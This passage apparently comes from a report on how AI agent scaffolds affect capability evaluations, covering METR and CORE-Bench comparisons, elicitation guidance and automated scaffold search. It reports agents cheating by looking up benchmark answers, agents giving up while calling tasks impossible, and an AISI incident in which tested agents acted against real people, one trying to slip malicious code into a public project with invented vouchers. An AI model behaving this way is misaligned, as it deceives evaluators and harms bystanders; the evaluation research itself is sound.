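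The fraud and leakage half used a simple scaffold that told the model to plan before using tools and to reflect on what it had already done. Some simulated tools were not realistic enough. An imitation of GitHub's search, for example, did not accept search terms that work on the real site, so agents that used them failed. Seah and colleagues also concluded that agent tests may need extra controls, such as a way to stop an agent that keeps repeating itself.

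### Keeping a scaffold working

A reference scaffold needs regular upkeep because models and their providers' software keep changing. For example, the move to a new OpenAI interface increased METR's token use. Maintainers also have to record which version produced each result. AISI's *CyberGym*, an Inspect version of a benchmark on reproducing software flaws, lists a GPT-4.1 result from May 2026 with the evaluation's version number, the number of tasks and the command that started the run, including a limit of 202 messages. A later user can then tell whether a different score might come from a software change.

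Maintainers need to check how a scaffold handles tool calls with every new model. The ReAct pseudocode assumes that the model always returns an action, but models don't always do so. AISI told agents based on nine models to call a tool on every turn, and two of them did so on fewer than half of their turns. The maintainer must decide whether the scaffold should stop, send a reminder or continue when the model doesn't call a tool, and a rule that works for one model may end another's runs too early.

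In a third of its runs in the joint exercise, Model F called a tool that didn't exist, and most of these calls were to a tool named "unknown". The model may have invented the name, but if the software filled it in when it could not read the model's request, the fault was in the scaffold.

The scaffold's limit on output length can also affect models unequally. The same limit cut off 7.4% of Model E's Python outputs and 1.7% of Model F's, probably because Model E produced longer ones.

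Evaluators find many of these problems by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote, did and saw. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from 71 security tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up readily on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said the task was impossible with the information provided. All of these attempts could count as failures in the pass rate, although a refusal or a blocked request is weak evidence of what the model can do.

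Comparing scaffolds can help evaluators choose which transcripts to read. METR looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, then read the transcripts from those tasks by hand. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected the scores. This method can't detect a fault that affects every scaffold equally.

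Some of those faults lie in the tasks. One Intercode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also searched failed attempts for phrases associated with faults in the test machines, such as "Service unavailable", and found them in 13% of Model E's and 40% of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so these percentages don't measure how many failures the faults caused.

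Transcripts can also reveal successes that shouldn't count. CAISI built an AI tool to search its logs and found GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, looking up answers to Cybench exercises online. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had allowed internet access so agents could install software they needed, and o3 used it to read later versions of the code it was supposed to repair. Successful cheating was rare, and CAISI found it in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. It depended on the tools the scaffold supplied, and the more capable models were better at using them. NIST (2025) therefore recommends that each benchmark have standard rules about what agents may use.

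### When to change the reference

A fixed scaffold saves work because the evaluator debugs one program and can reuse old results. If the scaffold is public, as Inspect's ReAct agent is, other people can repeat the test. These advantages make it harder to replace the scaffold when a better one appears. In 2024, AISI listed new agent frameworks among the developments that could justify testing a model again.

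Suppose an evaluator has results for 20 models and adopts a new scaffold. At METR's scale of about 1,000 runs per model, retesting every model would take about 20,000 runs, and some of the older models may no longer be available. The evaluator could instead retest three models and adjust the other scores by the average change, but this works only if the new scaffold raises every model's score by about the same amount. In the AgencyBench comparison, changing the scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

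Keeping the old scaffold also has a drawback unrelated to whether it was ever strong enough to bring out a model's full capability. Developers now release some models specifically for their own scaffolds. METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for the Codex scaffold, is much better at using it than GPT-5 is. If more models become specialised in this way, a common scaffold will be unfamiliar to each of them, and their scores will differ partly because some adapt to it better than others.

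## Do reference scaffolds bring out what a model can do?

Even a well-maintained reference scaffold can be too weak, so that the evaluator measures less capability than the model has. This is called *under-elicitation*. Evaluators can check for it by running the model in its developer's own scaffold, which has usually had much more engineering work. METR tried this and found no clear difference. But when other researchers moved one of the same models to its developer's scaffold on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, its score nearly doubled.

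### METR's comparison with vendor scaffolds

In February 2026, METR compared the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It used bootstrap samples to judge whether chance could explain the differences. In the simplest kind of bootstrap, a computer draws tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. Some tasks appear more than once and others drop out. The computer then recalculates both time horizons from the existing results, and repeats the process many times. A lead that depends on a few tasks will disappear in many of the samples.

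Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the results lean towards Triframe. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires one scaffold to win about 97.5% of the samples. A noisy test can miss a moderate difference, and METR concludes only that the vendor scaffolds don't make a huge one.

A faulty connection between the vendor scaffolds and METR's tasks could have hidden an advantage of those scaffolds. METR corrected the scoring faults it found in the transcript check described earlier. That check covered only tasks where the vendor scaffolds did much worse, so the corrections probably favoured the vendor scaffolds. METR also scanned the runs for cheating.

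The token budget may also have been too small. Opus had 8 million tokens per run in both scaffolds, and GPT-5 had 16 million. When METR plotted scores at smaller token limits, Opus's scores in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements from vendor scaffolds either. Repeating the comparison with the strongest current models would be harder, because METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

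METR had also found only a small gain from scaffolds in an experiment it published in March 2024. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks held out from development. With METR's basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the further-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR's final scaffold had more tools and generated eight possible actions at each step, from which a model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

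OpenAI's training had therefore contributed far more than METR's scaffold. METR cautioned that it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have exaggerated the benefit of OpenAI's training. It had also tried few techniques and believed substantial improvement was still possible.

More recent evidence also suggests that a simple scaffold is often enough for capable models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that, on software repairs, the advantage of complex scaffolds over the minimal mini-SWE-agent generally shrank as models became stronger.

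### What happened on CORE-Bench

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The HAL team built a scaffold for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, and used it for every model. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent the team a version that ran in Claude Code. The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives results for four models.

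| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 was also cheaper to run in Claude Code. HAL's results pages list a cost of $87 for that evaluation (*Claude Code*) and $169 for the one in CORE-Agent (*Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*).

The rise from 42% to 78% came before any corrections to the grading. Carlini had noticed that the automatic grader rejected some valid answers, for example because of tiny numerical differences. The HAL team checked Opus's answers by hand, accepted them on eight tasks and removed a ninth whose data was no longer online. This raised the Claude Code score to 95%. That score can't be fairly compared with CORE-Agent's 42%, which came from the old grading.

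The later study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), corrected the benchmark much more extensively. It found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer from existing files without reproducing the underlying paper's results. The study removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. The new version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, of which only 14 are unedited originals. Its grading is also more tolerant of rounding.

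| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Vendor scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

The eight grading errors found in 2025 can't fully explain why Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent rose from 42% to 82%. Even if the old grader had wrongly failed CORE-Agent on all eight, correcting them would have raised the score only to 27 of 44, or 61%. The rest of the increase must come from the other changes to the tasks and grading, or from differences between the runs, but we can't separate these causes using the published scores.

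On the corrected benchmark, Opus 4.5 solved only three more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and it had extended reasoning switched on only in Claude Code. The original 36-point gap is therefore poor evidence that vendor scaffolds are much better. But GPT-5.4's gap on the corrected benchmark was even larger. It scored 44 points higher in Codex than in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning effort. An evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could do about half of these tasks, when it could do nearly all of them.

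### Why the comparisons disagree

Vendor scaffolds may do worse in automated tests because their developers expect a person to be present. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering the user further help, such as saving its changes to git, even though there was no user. Codex may have succeeded less often in METR's tests as a result. But this can't be a serious handicap in every test, because GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 37 of 39 CORE-Bench tasks, also without a user.

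Developers may also train models inside their own scaffolds, which would make other scaffolds unfamiliar. The HAL team suggested this as a reason for Opus 4.5's improvement in Claude Code. It also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Both explanations fit the results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but neither fits those for the next model, Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and only 36 in Claude Code.

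Most of GPT-5.4's gap doesn't seem to depend on a special match with Codex either. The model scored 33 points higher in OpenCode, which isn't an OpenAI product, than in CORE-Agent, although its reasoning setting was higher in OpenCode. CORE-Agent seems to have suited GPT-5.4 unusually badly. Nadgir and colleagues report that on one task, the format of the model's output made CORE-Agent stop before the analysis had run.

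Training experiments give more direct evidence that familiarity matters. *Finding the Right Fit* describes results from Polar, a system that trains models inside existing scaffolds by rewarding successful attempts. The same model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its own vendor's scaffold, and 22.6 points from training in Codex, probably because it already worked well in Qwen Code and had much more to learn about Codex. How much this applies to a released model depends on how its developer trained it. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice GPT-5's time horizon in Codex, but even a smaller improvement could matter.

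Tests of newer models don't settle whether a vendor's scaffold is the best one for its model. *EvoX* (2026) compared six scaffolds and found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra did best in Codex. *Finding the Right Fit* tested the same two models on other tasks and found that Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, but it was only 2 to 5 points behind, with one counted run per task. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve scaffolds, compared a shared scaffold with the vendor's on 20 model-task pairs. The shared scaffold did better on 11 and the vendor's on 9, but both GPT models did clearly better in Codex when the scaffold they had to improve was for GAIA questions.

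The kind of task may explain some of these conflicting results. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent toolkit and in an independent scaffold, deepagents, on the same 80 private programming tasks. The toolkit solved 48.8% and deepagents 50.0%. The toolkit was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks that involved repairing or extending existing software, but about 24 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in another experiment. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while much of the work in CORE-Bench is getting other people's old code to run, so a scaffold could easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

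Unequal limits also complicate the CORE-Bench results. Nadgir and colleagues allowed CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. The extra time can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly in CORE-Agent, but the shorter limit may have lowered the vendor scaffolds' scores. On one task, Opus 4.5 worked out the right answer in Claude Code but ran out of time before submitting it.

Even the version of a vendor scaffold can affect a model's accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, where the agent ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

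I think how evaluators choose the reference scaffold matters at least as much as any of these differences. METR chose a reference scaffold for each model, while HAL gave every model the same one. METR's result therefore supports choosing among several reference scaffolds for each model, and is weaker evidence about using one scaffold for all of them.

### Budgets that agents leave unused

A tie between two scaffolds doesn't show that either has brought out everything the model can do. Both may let the agent stop too early. Raising the token budget, as METR did, helps only if the agent uses the extra tokens.

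A 2026 case study tested this on optimization tasks. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had to write instructions for a poem-generating model so that the poems would please a judge whose preferences the agent didn't know. It could submit poems for scoring, up to a fixed number of scores. When the researchers raised this limit, the agent requested more scores but used a much smaller share of those allowed.

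The researchers then changed the prompt to tell the agent that very high scores were possible and to advise it to keep trying different ideas. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its final answer, a fresh copy took over with a summary and all the earlier results. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

Forcing the agent to continue worked less well. When the scaffold prevented the agent from finishing until it had used 95% of its allowance, the agent wasted scores on large batches of poems from prompts it had already tested. When the scaffold only prompted it repeatedly to work harder, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it could make no further progress. These runs had, on average, more than half of their allowance left.

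The case study covers only one kind of task, and its prompt revealed that a nearly perfect solution existed, which an agent facing a real problem may not know. Still, the case study suggests a limit to METR's check with 32 million tokens. That check makes it unlikely that Claude Code had run out of tokens, but agents in both scaffolds may have given up on tasks they could have finished. METR thinks that prompts that discourage giving up early could moderately improve the results in Claude Code and Codex.

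### Equal averages can hide different successes

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Because the totals are equal, it must have solved six tasks only in CORE-Agent and six only in OpenCode.

| | OpenCode solved | OpenCode failed |
|---|---|---|
| **CORE-Agent solved** | 26 | 6 |
| **CORE-Agent failed** | 6 | 1 |

The model solved 38 tasks, or 97%, using the two scaffolds combined, and it solved the remaining one using Claude Code. It therefore solved every task in at least one scaffold, although the averages alone would suggest that it fails about one task in six.

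Some of these differences are probably due to chance. If each scaffold's seven failures had been spread at random over the 39 tasks, about 1.3 tasks (7 × 7 / 39) would have failed in both, and one did. A failure in one scaffold therefore did little to predict a failure in the other. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference was chance, but Nadgir and colleagues repeated only the runs in Codex.

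The scaffolds failed for different reasons, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. Across the three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity, compared with none of OpenCode's 20. Most of OpenCode's failures were timeouts or problems installing software, and the shorter time limit probably contributed to these.

Running a model several times may sometimes substitute for testing it with a second scaffold. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffold settings on long AI research tasks. When it counted the best of three attempts, no model's score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of the three attempts depended more on the scaffold.

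An evaluator can trust a reference scaffold's genuine successes, and a well-chosen scaffold may also give a good estimate of average performance, as it seems to on METR's tasks. The failures need checking, and the cheapest way is to rerun the failed tasks in a different scaffold. For Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, this would have meant rerunning seven tasks, and OpenCode would have solved six of them if it had performed as it did in the study. The combined score from both scaffolds helps estimate an upper limit, but it is fair for ranking models only if every model gets the same extra attempts.

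## What does it mean to assume the strongest available scaffold?

An evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's capabilities can assume that the model's user will have the strongest scaffold available. This assumption has a definite meaning only once the evaluator specifies the user, because a government laboratory, a criminal gang and a curious student could build very different agents around the same model.

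Let C(m, k, t) be the set of configurations that someone could build around a given model with money m, skill k and time t. As before, s(c) is the score under configuration c. The model's capability in that person's hands is

Cap(m, k, t) = max s(c) over all c in C(m, k, t).

Extra money, skill or time can add configurations to the set but not remove any, so it never lowers this maximum. Applying the rule means assuming that the person finds the best configuration in the set. A real attacker could easily miss it, since they may have no test tasks for comparing configurations. But an attacker can also try one scaffold and switch to another if it fails. That sequence counts as a configuration, and it can outperform either scaffold alone, as a combination of two scaffolds did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

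### Four meanings of "strongest"

"Strongest" can mean the best configuration the evaluator has, the best that is public, the best that a particular malicious person or group could build, or the best that could exist.

The choice changes what the evaluator has to run. In the 81-configuration example, suppose that the evaluator wrote the planner with rater and the domain tools, and has published neither. Suppose also that someone has just released an open-source scaffold that the evaluator has never used. With 100 tasks and five repeats, the work comes to this:

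| Meaning of "strongest" | Configurations | Runs | Cost at $1.84 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best the evaluator has | 81 | 40,500 | $75,000 |
| Best that is public | 54 | 27,000 | $50,000 |
| Best a novice could build | 18 | 9,000 | $17,000 |
| Best a skilled group could build | 108 | 54,000 | $99,000 |
| Best that could exist | no complete list | – | – |

For the public best, the evaluator leaves out the private planner and the private tools. That leaves two scaffolds, two tool sets, three token budgets and three helper settings, which make 36 configurations. The new public scaffold adds 18, for a total of 54. The novice can download any of the three public scaffolds but can't connect helper models, so only 18 of the 54 are available to them. The skilled group can write its own planner and domain tools, so it can build everything the evaluator has, plus 27 configurations with the new scaffold.

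Neither actor has to give up the large token budget. The evaluator pays to run 100 tasks five times each, while an attacker may care about only one target. At the earlier price of $12.50 for reading 10 million tokens, $1,000 would buy 80 long runs against that target. Skill may therefore limit many attackers more than money does.

The evaluator's best configuration can be too strong or too weak a test, depending on the attacker. If the private planner scores highest, its score may overstate what the novice could do. The same 81 configurations understate what the skilled group could do if the new scaffold, which is not among them, would have scored higher.

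Since only the maximum matters, the evaluator can skip any configuration that cannot be the best. For example, if a larger token budget never lowers the score, the evaluator can drop the small and medium budgets, which cuts each list to a third of its length. The total cost falls by much less, because the long runs cost the most.

For the best that could exist, the evaluator can only search for better designs and add an allowance for those the search missed.

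### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to a strongest-scaffold rule. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories agree to avoid under-elicitation by using "at least state-of-the-art techniques", such as adapting the scaffold, tools and computing power, or training the model further. At a minimum, they agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk.

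They also agree to match the model's expected use, including its scaffold and tools. Expected use covers products the developer is planning, and products others have built on similar models if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use. This requirement is important for risks that involve no attacker. For example, if the worry is that an agent might sabotage the company that made it, the relevant scaffold is the one the company's own staff use.

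Appendix 3.2 therefore makes a named actor's best configuration the minimum, and the words "state-of-the-art" raise the standard above it. A developer worried only about the novice in the example could not stop at 18 configurations if researchers had already shown that planners with raters work better. It is unclear how far above the minimum a developer must go, since the appendix names techniques but doesn't specify how many designs to try.

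The UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities", partly because elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to judge what different malicious actors could achieve, distinguishing them by their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. The first two split k into two kinds of skill. A chemist who can't program and a programmer who knows no chemistry would get different results from the same model, so the evaluator would have to test a separate configuration for each.

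Much of AISI's protocol is a checklist. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, repair gross failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. An outsider can check whether a team followed these steps more easily than whether it reached the model's maximum performance.

In the United States, CAISI has drafted voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and says that the draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

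Like the draft, the network asks evaluators to consider comparability between models, similarity to real use, and cost. Each can conflict with a rule to assume the strongest scaffold, which may differ between models, be unlike anything in use, or be expensive to find. The network wants elicitation to reach "a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which is the upper limit of a model's capability only if the evaluator is trying to measure that limit.

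The network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. For scaffold design, it refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and a METR protocol. The network's members have therefore published shared advice on how to run elicitation experiments, such as keeping tuning tasks separate from those used for the final score, but not on which scaffolds to try.

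### What AI companies commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025 and found that seven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covered elicitation. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Anthropic's commitments on elicitation have become less specific with each major revision of its policy. The 2023 version included figures such as using 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced these with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because specific methods go out of date. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and contains no elicitation procedure. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evaluations and its reasoning about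 them. Readers can judge from each report how hard the company tried, but the policy no longer sets a standard for that effort.

Having a stated standard helped expose shortfalls. Anthropic's (2026) update history for the policy includes an October 2024 review in which the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

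In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, elicitation is "designed to detect the threshold levels of capability" at which the risk of severe harm rises. This is a narrower aim than finding a model's maximum capability. It can require much less testing, but only if the model crosses the threshold, because the evaluator can then stop at the first configuration that does so.

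The three companies' thresholds describe types of actor. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's lower threshold concerns help for people with a basic technical background, and Google DeepMind's concerns actors with low to medium resources. For novel weapons, Anthropic's covers a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. But these descriptions give little indication of how well the actors could build an agent, so evaluators have to estimate that skill separately. A novice in biology may be an excellent programmer, or may download a scaffold that an excellent programmer has published.

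Developers differ more in what they report doing than in what they promise. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation eight developers reported for their then-current models. Anthropic described flexible token limits, tools, prompts revised after studying failures, and versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained not to refuse. OpenAI reported up to twelve attempts per task for GPT-5 but did not specify which tests used custom scaffolds. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in security tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For machine-learning research tasks, it used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

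### A different scaffold for each model

The rule picks the strongest scaffold separately for each model, so the choice can differ between models, as in the AgencyBench comparison. This answers the objection that "the strongest scaffold" doesn't exist because no scaffold is best for every model. However, the evaluator must try several scaffolds every time a new model comes out.

Tuning each model separately also makes models harder to compare, because part of a gap in scores, such as a gap between METR's time horizons, may come from staff putting more effort into one model than another. The International Network says that scoring should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may differ when the goal is best performance, since a badly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants both proper elicitation and consistent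 protocols across models.

Evaluators can get some of both by spending equal effort on each model instead of testing every model in the same configuration. Each model would get the same list of candidate scaffolds, number of trial runs and amount of staff time. Evaluators could also publish each model's score on a common scaffold next to its best score. Equal effort still isn't perfectly fair, because staff know some models better than others, but it removes the most obvious source of bias.

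Unequal effort can have legal consequences as well as distort a ranking. Under the European Commission's code, a developer can skip independent outside testing for a particular risk if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If staff spent months eliciting the old model's capabilities and an afternoon on the new one's, the new model might score lower and qualify for the exemption even if it was more capable. The code asks developers to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error in this comparison, but eliciting both models with comparable effort would prevent much of that error.

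### Too little time and access

A more practical objection is that outside evaluators often don't have time to do the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At METR's best pace of about 1,000 runs a day, even the novice's 9,000 runs in the example would take nine days.

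The European code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. It also asks developers to give evaluators enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the scores. In the example, the 27,000 runs for the public best would take up nearly all of those 20 days, leaving almost no time for debugging.

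Access to the model matters as much as time. Evaluators often have what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read outputs but not examine or change the model. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and train it further. Someone who stole the model, or downloaded an open-weight one, could train it to be better at a dangerous task. An evaluator with black-box access can't test that configuration, however many scaffolds they try.

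Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, and a version of the model without safeguards would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for instance by letting evaluators use some of the deeper methods through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the model. They also point out that more time and access can correct overestimates as well as underestimates, because evaluators can repeat tests that gave surprising results and learn more about what they are testing.

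An evaluator with little time can still report a useful result if it claims only what it tested. For example, it can accurately describe its own best result as "the best of four configurations, tried over five days without further training." That result is much weaker evidence of what a skilled group could achieve in six months. A developer could narrow this gap with little effort by sharing its strongest internal scaffold, so that outside staff could spend their few days trying to improve on it.

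### Worst cases beyond any real attacker

The rule can also overstate risk. An evaluator might combine a private scaffold, a model without safeguards and a huge token budget, and find a capability that no attacker could elicit. A company might then withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

Specifying the actor solves only part of this problem, and accounting for cost solves more of it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a sample threshold for automated cyberattacks. A model reaches it only if the attacks would cost no more than hiring human experts to do the same work. An attack that costs $50,000 with a given configuration would not count if a consultant could do it for $5,000, though the configuration might still matter to an attacker who can't find a willing consultant.

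Estimates of what an attacker can do also go out of date. Once someone publishes a scaffold similar to the private one in the example, anyone can use it, and an open-weight model can't be recalled. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast future capabilities. On this view, an evaluator should keep the two results separate. The score from configurations that today's attackers could build informs the release decision, and the score from the strongest configuration shows what attackers may be able to do later. Reporting only the stronger score would hide how much time there is to prepare.

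### The hazard of testing strong configurations

Strong configurations can also cause harm during the test. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing on simulated computer networks took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. To see what the models could do at full strength, AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both settings as common practice in the field.

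AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The configuration included an internet connection, so the agents had not broken out of their test machines.

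AISI had not expected actions of this extent and severity, but the programmer Willison (2026) found them "entirely unsurprising" given that combination of settings. An error in some prompts also contributed by leading the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task, although agents in other runs misbehaved even with correct instructions. Checking that every task has a permitted solution therefore protects bystanders as well as the accuracy of the score.

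AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. But assuming the strongest scaffold means running many powerful configurations, and nobody could watch 40,500 runs by hand. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert only after data had begun to leave its systems. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

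These controls may make the tested agent somewhat weaker than an attacker's. Evaluators can remove much of the difference by copying the software an agent is likely to need onto a closed network, but an attacker's agent could still download a tool that nobody thought to copy.

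## How can a program search for a stronger agent design?

All 81 configurations in the example use scaffolds that someone has already written. A stronger scaffold may be possible, and an evaluator measuring the upper limit of a model's capability needs to find it, or at least learn how hard it is to find. Engineers usually improve a scaffold by reading failed runs, changing the code and testing again. A program can now do much of this work, because a scaffold consists of code and prompts, which current models write well.

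Most of these programs use the same loop:

```
archive = starting designs, with their scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose(archive)
    design = propose(parent, archive)        # a model usually writes it
    score, logs = run(design, tuning tasks)
    archive = archive + (design, score, logs)
best = design in archive with the highest score
result = run(best, held-out tasks)
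```

The program uses the tuning tasks to guide its search and the held-out tasks only at the end, to measure the final design. The model that writes new designs, the *designer*, can be the model under test or a different one.

In the security exercise, the starting design might be the simple loop, which passes on only the first page of a command's output. The designer reads the logs, notices that several runs failed because the useful line was on page 30, and adds a tool for searching long outputs. The program then scores the new scaffold. Later designs can build on this one if the score rises. If it falls, the record stays in the archive and the designer can avoid repeating the mistake. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes a similar outline called "sample-evaluate-iterate".

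Search methods differ in three ways. The first is what the program may change, which can be the prompts alone, a list of optional features, or all of the scaffold's code. The second is how it proposes new designs, including which earlier designs it starts from and how much information it gets about what went wrong. The third is how it allocates scoring runs, since the same number of runs can test a few designs thoroughly or many designs roughly.

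### The first searches, in 2024

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, let the program change almost everything about an agent's design. In their method, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 designed each new agent and wrote it as a Python function. To start the search, the researchers supplied a framework of under 100 lines for tasks such as calling a model, and an archive of well-known hand-made designs.

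In each round, the designer read the archive, described a new idea, turned it into code and revised it twice to make sure it was new. If the code failed during testing, the designer could try up to five times to fix it. Every design then went into the archive, even if it scored badly, because part of a poor design can be useful later. On a set of grid puzzles, the best agent used a feedback system that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first.

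The searches ran for 30 rounds on each of four benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 as the model inside the agents. On reading comprehension, the best discovered agent scored 79.4, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-made design. On mathematics, the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. The gains on science and general knowledge were only 3 to 4 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better design can catch a model's slips but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

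Scoring the designs for the grid puzzles took 2,500 attempts (25 rounds of 20 puzzles, each repeated five times). These were cheap because every task was a single question. At HAL's average price of $1.84 per run, 2,500 runs would cost $4,600.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, searched over a narrower set of designs. A workflow in AFlow is a planned sequence of model calls, such as writing five answers and then choosing the most common. The program arranges workflows in a tree, in which each new workflow is a revision of its parent. It chooses the next parent from the highest-scoring workflows and the blank one it started with, picking workflow *i* with probability

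P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of workflow *i*, s_max is the best score and α controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With λ set to 0.2, the program shares a fifth of the probability equally among the candidates. If there are four, even the worst has a 5% chance. Keeping the blank workflow on the list lets the program start again if revisions of the current leaders have stopped helping.

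AFlow searches for up to 20 rounds, scores each workflow five times, and stops early if the leading scores no longer improve. It also saves money by tuning on only some of the tasks. Before the search, it runs the blank workflow five times and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most, since a task that every design passes, or every design fails, can't help to choose between them.

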